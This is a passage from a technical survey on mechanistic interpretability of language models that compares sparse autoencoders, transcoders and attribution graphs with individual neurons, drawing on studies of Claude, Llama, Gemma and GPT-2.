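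A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest encoder outputs for each token, setting the others to zero. This resembles the selection step in a codebook, except that each chosen latent keeps its own strength. Other designs let the number of active latents vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and BatchTopK limits the total across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is.

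A poor choice of $K$ can sharply reduce the share of features that TopK recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them with $K$ at 20 but only 23.4 per cent with $K$ at 50. Nobody knows the right $K$ for a real language model in advance.

### The first comparisons with neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents, which they compared with neurons in the strict sense, not with coordinates of the MLP's output.

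One member of the team scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from 412 intervals across the units' whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if you look just at the examples that activate it most. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. In a second test, the language model Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to guess which next tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

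One of the latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so studying the neurons one at a time would not have revealed anything specific to Arabic. A dictionary for a second model, trained from a different random start, contained a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

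This is good evidence that the latents in that model were easier to describe than the neurons, but the human scores come from one person on a very small network. The automated tests also have a problem, since dictionaries trained on randomised networks sometimes earned similar scores in later work cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues.

Cunningham and colleagues studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. GPT-4 read some of the text on which a latent was most active and wrote a description, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. A latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The team scored 150 latents and compared them with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. In the early layers the latents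 scored far higher than the rest. By layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage.

The typical description was far from perfect. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents in one dictionary, without selection, with scores from −0.11 to 0.57 and an average of about 0.31. The comparison also shows little about neurons, because the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons and were no easier to interpret than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues report mixed success on the MLPs. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active often enough to score.

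They also tested whether latents could isolate a piece of behaviour. They gave the model sentences to complete, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and copied in latent strengths from a version with Vanessa in place of Bob. Copying a few latents brought the model's prediction closer to the Vanessa version than copying the same number of principal components did, but the test did not include neurons.

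### A commercial model

Both experiments used models far smaller than the ones people talk to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. Many latents were "dead", which they defined as inactive across a sample of ten million tokens.

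| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary left most of its capacity unused, but it still had over four times as many live latents as the next largest. Larger dictionaries also tend to split a latent into several narrower ones, which makes it harder to say that any one dictionary is the correct list of features.

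Some of the latents are much more abstract than "Arabic script". One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to mistakes in computer code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that this latent is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero, so it detects more than typing errors in code.

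Templeton and colleagues then set the latent to three times its highest natural value while the model processed correct code, and the model output a false error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. Another latent responds to functions that add numbers. When they turned it up, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, with the explanation that the function returns the sum.

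These results are hard to explain if the latents only summarize the training text. However, the experiments used extreme settings. The best-known demonstration, in which Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, set the latent to ten times its maximum, and a latent with a ReLU can never reach a negative setting on its own. The experiments show that the network can respond to these directions in the expected way, but they show less about what the directions do at ordinary strengths.

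### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation vector contains at one point in the network, but not how the network computed those contents. If an analyst finds a "Texas" latent in one layer and an "Austin" latent a few layers later, the MLPs in between can mix the "Texas" latent with everything else in the residual stream, so its effect on the "Austin" latent may differ for every sentence.

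A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input, $u$, and tries to predict the MLP's output, $m$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,u + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert m - \hat{m}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

An analyst can then put the transcoder in the MLP's place. When latent $i$ is active, it adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its column in the decoder. A latent $j$ in a later layer reads the stream with its encoder row, $e_j$. Leaving aside the normalisation step, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

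$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every sentence. The text matters only through $z_i$.

One complication is that networks often build up a feature over several layers. Separate transcoders would show this as a chain of nearly identical latents. A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent read from the stream in one layer and write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all the later ones:

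$$z^{(i)} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\,u^{(i)} + b^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{m}^{(j)} = b^{(j)}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le j} W^{(i \to j)}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{(i)}$$

Researchers train all the layers of a cross-layer transcoder together, minimizing the sum of their errors plus a sparsity penalty, and often replace the plain ReLU with JumpReLU. Each latent can write to its own layer and every later one, so one latent can stand for a whole chain of features across layers. This requires a separate decoder for each layer a latent writes to, so a 26-layer network needs 351 decoders, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders.

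### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show which latents contributed to the answer on one prompt and which other latents activated them. They replaced the MLPs with a transcoder and added back whatever it failed to predict, so that the output on that prompt stayed the same. They also fixed the attention patterns at their values on the prompt. The input to each latent was then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the token embeddings and the leftover errors, and each contribution became an arrow in the graph. The full graph had far too many arrows to read, so they kept only those that mattered most to the answer and grouped latents with similar roles.

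In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin or worked out the state first. In the graph, latents for Dallas led to latents for Texas, and latents active on the word "capital" led to latents that prompt the model to name a capital. The two paths met at latents that make "Austin" more likely. The graph also had a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes.

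To test this, they turned down the Texas latents in the original model and turned on California latents that they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". It still named a capital, but for California instead of Texas, as one would expect if the Texas latents carried the intermediate step.

*ADAG* (2026) reports similar experiments on the same question in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that automatically groups the units of the graph into clusters. Steering a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from Austin to Texas, which had a probability of 93 per cent. The model apparently still represented the state but not the request for its capital. Steering the cluster for Dallas and Texas cut the probability of Austin to 53 per cent and raised the probabilities of Oklahoma and Atlanta. Several clusters for other states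 hardly affected the answer. These results support the idea that models take two steps, but they don't show that the steps can be found only by using latents. Arora and colleagues have traced the same task through neurons.

The method also revealed steps that researchers would not have thought to look for. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents were active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", which ended that line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. When asked for 36 + 59, the model had one set of latents for sums ending in 5 and another for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50, which together give 95.

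Other researchers can now draw such graphs for open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It also automates part of the work of interpreting the graphs by generating variants of the prompt that keep its structure but change the places or things mentioned.

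The need for a transcoder still limits which models people can study. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) combines attribution graphs for 20 replies that small models gave to people disclosing suicidal thoughts, to find the concepts that recur in inattentive replies. Most of the paper concerns larger models, but it could not graph those because they lacked suitable transcoders or public weights. One of the three small models also lacked a transcoder, so a related model was used in its place. The paper presents the graphs only as descriptions, not as accounts of what caused the replies.

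### Finding concepts nobody listed

In 2025, SAEs did badly in two large comparisons with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues summarise one by Kantamneni and others, which used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE latents did no better than those using the original activations. The other comparison found SAEs similarly weak at detection and also weak at steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

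Peng and colleagues argue that these tests used SAEs for the wrong job. In each one, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect or produce it. The latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain more information about basketball players than the activation did. A classifier trained on labelled examples can use the activation directly, but somebody has to supply the labels, so it doesn't help a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. An SAE can produce a long list of candidate concepts without labelled examples, and the researcher can search that list for the ones that matter.

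Their main example is a system that Movva and others built to find out what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, picks the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a given subject get more clicks. The system produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

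Researchers have used the same approach to study AI systems. Movva and others applied it to the human judgments that companies use to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic replies and tended to reject those emphasising environmental sustainability. Tjuatja and Neubig compared two sizes of the language model OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. In biology, researchers have used SAEs trained on protein models to find features of amino acids that predict how well a protein withstands heat.

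A candidate concept is also easy to check. If a researcher uses a latent to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can test it by labeling the headlines for surprise directly, without using the latent. The hypothesis can still be right even if the latent missed half of the surprising headlines, although missing that many would make it useless as a detector.

The list of latents has to be searchable. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that finding the interesting latents is now harder than learning them. They built a map for browsing the 36,864 latents of a single layer in SmolLM2, a small language model. A search can find only concepts that the dictionary has learned, so a failed search doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

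Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers care most about steering, and that SAEs may yet become competitive at it. Their distinction explains the mixed results well, although they drew it after the results were known. It also separates two easily confused claims, that latents summarize text well and that a network computes with them. The headline system would work just as well if its latents were only good summaries of English text, because its output is ultimately checked against headlines and clicks. The Dallas experiment depends on the latents matching steps in the model's computation. Success at discovering patterns in data is therefore a good reason to train SAEs, but only weak evidence that latents are the units in which a network computes.

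## The case for keeping the network's own neurons

Neurons come with the network, whereas codes and latents require extra training. Neurons also account for all of an MLP's output and are the same for everyone who studies the model. Codes and latents therefore have to do clearly better to be worth the extra work. Tamkin and colleagues found that codes did much better, but Arora and colleagues argue that comparisons with neurons have often used the wrong values as the neurons and a poor method for identifying the important ones.

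### One code against the best neuron

In the state-machine experiment, Tamkin and colleagues treated each code as a detector for one state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's appearances that it detects. A code is either on or off, so its precision and recall are fixed, but a neuron's depend on the threshold above which it counts as active. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. For each code, Tamkin and colleagues therefore set the neurons' thresholds to match the code's recall and reported the neuron with the highest precision.

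Suppose state 40 appears 100 times, and its code is active on 90 of those appearances and on 3 other tokens. The code's recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 90/93, or 97 per cent. To compare a neuron at the same recall, the analyst lowers its threshold until it also catches 90 appearances. If the neuron is then active on 38 other tokens, its precision is 90/128, or 70 per cent. If recall were not matched, the neuron might have scored close to 100 per cent precision by catching only a few easy cases. These counts are invented, but the precisions are close to the real averages of 97.1 per cent for codes and 70.5 per cent for the best neurons.

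A precision of 70.5 per cent is far above chance, since a random guess among 100 states would be right about 1 per cent of the time. Some neurons evidently track individual states fairly well, though anyone relying on them would be wrong about three times in ten. Tamkin and colleagues saw no consistent pattern in the tokens that activated the neurons most, which is a little surprising given that precision.

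For the 24-layer language model, they collected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as "years beginning with 2". They wrote a text-search pattern for each meaning, treated its matches as the correct answers, and compared codes with neurons at equal recall, as before. The codes' average precision was over 30 per cent higher than that of the best neurons. The patterns were rough (the one for countries missed some countries and spellings), which probably lowered the scores of both codes and neurons.

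The bigger problem is that Tamkin and colleagues wrote the patterns for codes they had already found readable. They acknowledge a slight bias towards codes and argue that searching every neuron in the network partly offsets it. The search does give neurons many chances to match, but only on patterns that were written to fit codes. Nobody ran the reverse test of writing patterns for readable neurons and looking for the best code for each. The result shows that the clearest codes have no equivalent among single neurons, but not that a typical code is clearer than a typical neuron.

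Tamkin and colleagues also most likely compared their codes with MLP output coordinates, not with neurons in the strict sense. They never define "neuron", but the 128 they count per MLP in the state-machine network match the width of the MLP's output, which is also what their codebooks replace. They say the language model has 410 million neurons, but that is its number of parameters. With 24 layers and a width of 1,024, it has about 25,000 MLP output coordinates, and about 98,000 neurons if its MLPs have the usual fourfold expansion. The architecture gives no reason for output coordinates to be meaningful, so if they did use them, 70.5 per cent understates what neurons can do by an unknown amount.

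### How few neurons a behaviour needs

Arora and colleagues counted how many neurons a network needs for one behaviour, rather than looking for one neuron per concept. They call such a set of neurons, together with the connections between them, a circuit. If a behaviour depended on slight contributions from every neuron, it would have no small circuit, and studying neurons would be hopeless even if each had a clear meaning.

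They used a benchmark by Marks and others that tests whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentences follow four templates.

| Start of sentence | Verb | With one noun changed | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
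| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

In the last two templates, the model has to ignore the noun nearest the verb. Arora and colleagues scored every unit in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences per template, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron separately at each token.

Besides faithfulness, defined earlier, they measured completeness, which is how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains when the circuit is the only thing missing:

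$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M \setminus C$ is the network with the circuit ablated. The best completeness score is 0. If ablating the circuit cuts the gap between the two verbs from 4 to 1, and ablating everything cuts it to 0, completeness is 0.25, and a quarter of the preference comes from outside the circuit. If either of two sets of neurons could produce the right verb on its own, each would have a perfect faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1, the worst possible score.

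The scores help explain why the task needed about a hundred times fewer neurons than MLP output coordinates. The highest-scoring output coordinates came mostly from the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons came from all depths of the network. The neurons' scores were also more extreme, so a few neurons accounted for more of the effect. Arora and colleagues found a similar hundredfold difference in Gemma-2-2B. Even so, circuits of SAE latents were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons.

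### Dividing the credit

The remaining gap came from the method of scoring neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons for every token, so ablating them one at a time would take far too long. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. They multiply the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This works well only if the rate is steady, but the network's nonlinear steps make it vary. Integrated gradients, the method in most earlier work, averages the rate at several points between the two sentences, but it is slow and can be noisy on deep networks.

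Arora and colleagues used RelP, short for relevance patching, which they developed at the same time as Jafari and others. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values on the sentence in question, then takes the gradient through the simpler network that results:

$$\text{score}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial\, m(M_{\text{rep}})}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences and $M_{\text{rep}}$ is the simplified network. It gives the same output as the original on that sentence, but different gradients.

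Llama uses SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives a credit of 2.18, more than the whole output. RelP treats the 0.88 as a constant, so the credit is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, equal to the output. RelP also treats attention patterns and the scale of the normalisation step as constants.

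Llama's MLPs also multiply two numbers to produce each neuron's activation. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. The ordinary gradient gives each number a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient through the product, so each number gets 3. With this rule, the credit adds up correctly from layer to layer, and RelP needs only one backward pass through the network, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment.

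Arora and colleagues use the simplified network only to help choose the neurons. They run the ablations on the original network, so a poor approximation would show up as a bad circuit. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons now did as well as SAE latents. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because it let a circuit include whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. However, the 200 neurons cover only the MLPs' part of the computation, since attention kept running normally.

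Neurons also needed considerably smaller circuits than the other units when Arora and colleagues scored units without the changed sentences. This matters because most interesting behaviour doesn't come with matched pairs of sentences to compare. RelP's advantage is less clear for whole attention heads and MLPs. On a public benchmark for finding circuits of these larger parts, its average score equalled that of a simpler gradient method.

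### From Dallas to Austin through neurons

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, to see whether they could use neurons to find the steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found with latents. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, then removed 12 by hand because they appeared in every circuit regardless of the task. This left 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which language models had written for an earlier project, and sorted them into six groups.

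| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | one specific to English, one multilingual, one for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | one for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | all include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | one for words ending in "un" |

The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model. To test them, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, when they turned down the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for another state.

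The neurons are less specific than their labels suggest. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and one responds mainly to Houston. On this prompt they function as a Dallas latent would, but an analyst who found the Houston neuron in another context would probably label it differently.

One neuron in layer 23 is more convincing. According to its description, it responds to "is" in statements about state capitals, and it had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset. For most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. Because the same neuron worked on many questions, this is good evidence that some single neurons have a consistent role. It also suggests that the model has information about the state available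 before it selects the capital.

They also looked for neurons that matched the latents Lindsey and colleagues had found in sums like 36 + 59. On 10,000 additions, they found at least one neuron for each possible last digit whose score reliably separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. They also found one that separated odd sums from even ones, which was not among the features reported from latents. Other researchers had already found such neurons in this kind of task. The new finding was that these neurons contribute to the answer as part of a traced circuit.

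These results do not directly compare neurons with cross-layer transcoders, because the two teams used different models. But Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the transcoder method, never reported what happens when neurons replace latents in the same tracing procedure. Ameisen and colleagues reported only a version that selected neurons by how active they were, and a very active neuron may have no effect on the answer.

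### Small circuits and several meanings

A neuron in a small circuit can have more than one meaning, even if narrow sentence templates reveal only one. One neuron in layer 19 helps the model with sentences like the one about the secretaries. It takes negative values on plural English subjects such as "they", and positive values on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". The second meaning never comes up in sentences about secretaries and cars, so the neuron looks as if it had only one.

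Arora and colleagues partly address this by describing a neuron's positive and negative values separately. This resolves that example, but the description of one layer-28 neuron's positive values in the same circuit still lists "car", "short" and "interesting". The descriptions can also miss a clear meaning. A person reading the examples found that positive values of one layer-17 neuron marked plural nouns in several languages, but the automatic description mentions "words indicating qualities or categories". Choosing neurons by their descriptions, as in the Dallas circuit, would miss neurons like this one.

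SAEs seem to help with this problem. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well a unit separates concepts by comparing the distributions of its activations for each one. In Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, SAEs separated concepts better than the base models' neurons did. They also allowed more precise control over individual concepts when the researchers partly suppressed a unit instead of switching it off. These results are compatible with the small circuits, because two hundred neurons can together produce the right verb even if each of them also does several other things in other texts.

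Another weakness is that the steering tests on groups covered 23 of the 257 neurons, hand-picked because they were easy to describe. The other 234 may include steps that fit the explanation less well. The full circuits are also too large for a person to read, as Arora and colleagues admit. When they traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons for verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80 per cent faithfulness. They have since automated the grouping and labelling in *ADAG*, so an analyst reads clusters instead of neurons, but the clusters are then the units and have to pass the same tests.

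Neurons also exist only inside MLPs, so listing what the residual stream or an attention output contains still requires a learned dictionary. A neuron circuit can show that one neuron affects another through an attention head, but it can't explain why the head attended to a particular token, because RelP holds attention patterns fixed.

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons may become more useful as network designs change. Newer MLPs that multiply pairs of numbers may have room for more features without losing sparsity, and mixture-of-experts models run only some of their MLPs on each token. This plausibly explains their results, but they did not test it by comparing older and newer designs.

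### Whether the same neurons recur

If neurons explain how a model does a task, the same neurons should matter across examples of that task and matter less for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both predictions on five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included two-digit addition, logic problems and multiple-choice science questions. For each example, they listed the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its lists.

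They measured consistency as the share of an example's list that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit, then the other five tasks' circuits, and compared the losses in accuracy. They did this with RelP and with EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients.

| Units | Scoring method | Consistency (%) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit (points) |
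|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

The same attention heads and MLPs recurred often, but mostly because every task needed them. The neurons were specific to their tasks, but few of them recurred. Ablating those few reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, and the difference averaged about half of the model's original accuracy. The main exception was a task that involves working out which of two people receives something, where ablating the neuron circuit made no difference.

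These results are weaker evidence against neurons than the low consistency suggests. In these models, 10 per cent is at least 22,000 neurons, compared with about 200 in the verb-agreement circuits, and many of the lower-ranked ones may have ranked that high by chance. Li and Subramani also found low consistency with smaller lists, but even their smallest contained over 2,000 neurons. The verb-agreement sentences are also unusually uniform, with the subject always in the same place, which makes it easier for the same neurons to recur. The single neuron in the capitals task shows that a neuron can recur, but doesn't establish that this is typical.

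The choice of scoring method is more worrying. For the same task, the neuron circuits found by RelP and EAP-IG shared on average only 16 per cent of their combined members. More than one set of neurons may pass the ablation tests, so neither method's result has a strong claim to be "the" circuit for addition.

Li and Subramani found much the same problem when they repeated the experiment with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. The latents were slightly more consistent than neurons on five of the six tasks, but far less consistent than heads and MLPs. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an extra 28.3 per cent of its original value with latents and 29.7 per cent with neurons. The result covers only one model, but it agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that latents have little advantage for locating the parts responsible for a behaviour. The stronger argument for latents is that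 each one is easier for people to interpret, which counting the units in a circuit doesn't test.

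## The case that no single set of units is correct

Some researchers doubt that there is one correct set of units for better methods to find, though the arguments for codes, latents and neurons all leave that possibility open. An activation vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in many ways, so a dictionary may reflect a choice about how to describe the network more than a discovery about it.

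In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of units as one that is unique (no alternative is equally good), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller meaningful parts). Leask and colleagues argue that SAE latents are neither complete nor atomic, and other teams have found that latents are often not unique either.

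### Splitting and combining

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and SAE training makes it likely.

Suppose base64 letters produce the activation (3, 1) and base64 digits produce (3, −1). A small dictionary with only one latent to spare will point it along (1, 0) with a strength of 3, which leaves a squared error of 1 on every token. A larger dictionary can give letters and digits a latent each and reconstruct both exactly. Each token still activates only one latent, since it is either a letter or a digit. However, the larger dictionary no longer has a latent for base64 in general.

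Larger dictionaries also combine features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations, and a blue square then activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, the sparsity penalty for using both is 2λ. A combined latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the "blue square" latent, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

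Neither process has an obvious end. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The last doubling in size still lowered the error slightly, from 1.21 to 1.14, so these results don't suggest a size at which the dictionary is complete.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

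Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out what a larger SAE adds. They take a latent from the larger SAE, add its contribution to the output of a smaller one, and check whether the reconstruction improves. For example, if the activation is (3, 2) and the smaller SAE has no latent for the second coordinate, adding a latent that contributes (0, 2) improves the reconstruction.

| Change to the smaller SAE | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
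|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 0) | 4 |
| add a latent that contributes (0, 2) | (3, 2) | 0 |
| add a latent that contributes (3, 0) | (6, 0) | 13 |
| swap that latent for the one already there | (3, 0) | 4 |

The latent in the second row is "novel" because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. The one in the third row is a "reconstruction" latent. The smaller SAE already has its information, so adding it would count that information twice. It has to replace its counterpart in the smaller SAE instead.

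Leask and colleagues sorted latents by the direction of their decoder vectors because testing every combination would take too long. They counted a latent in a larger GPT-2 SAE as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than at other times, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

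Leask and colleagues went in stages from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the others in groups. Adding and swapping each lowered the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries had missed some things entirely and described others too coarsely.

The 0.7 cutoff is a rough guide. "Blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to each of its parts, so it narrowly counts as a reconstruction latent. A combination of three perpendicular features would have a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel, although it adds no information. Such combinations probably don't account for most of the novel latents, because latents below the cutoff tended to lower the error when Leask and colleagues added them one at a time.

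### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries combine features, it should be possible to separate those features. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of on activations. It reconstructs each latent's decoder vector from a few "meta-latents". Ideally, it would reconstruct "blue square" as 0.71 times "blue" plus 0.71 times "square".

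The dictionary had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included ones for sports, Ireland and words beginning with R. In a test of the decompositions, a language model was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick that latent's own description from five. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

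The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a small SAE, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. This supports the idea that large dictionaries consist partly of combinations of the latents in small ones.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so "Einstein" may contain more than its listed parts. The test also examines only the geometry of those vectors, not how the network computes with them. If later layers respond to the whole "Einstein" direction and never to its parts, treating it as one unit is reasonable, even though an analyst can write it as a sum.

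### Changing only the random seed

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

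Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each, for an MLP in the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents each for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, so a researcher with only that run's dictionary might never have found the first latent.

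Earlier studies found more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent of latents in common, but with smaller dictionaries, and with ReLU and a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. They also found more overlap with that older design, and less overlap when dictionaries were larger or more latents were active per token. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features the model truly uses.

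### Which latents come back

Two training runs might produce different latents because there is no correct list, or because training often fails to find it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined these differences in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. They also compared several SAE designs, all with 16,384 latents.

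| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained (%) | Stable latents (%) | Unstable latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
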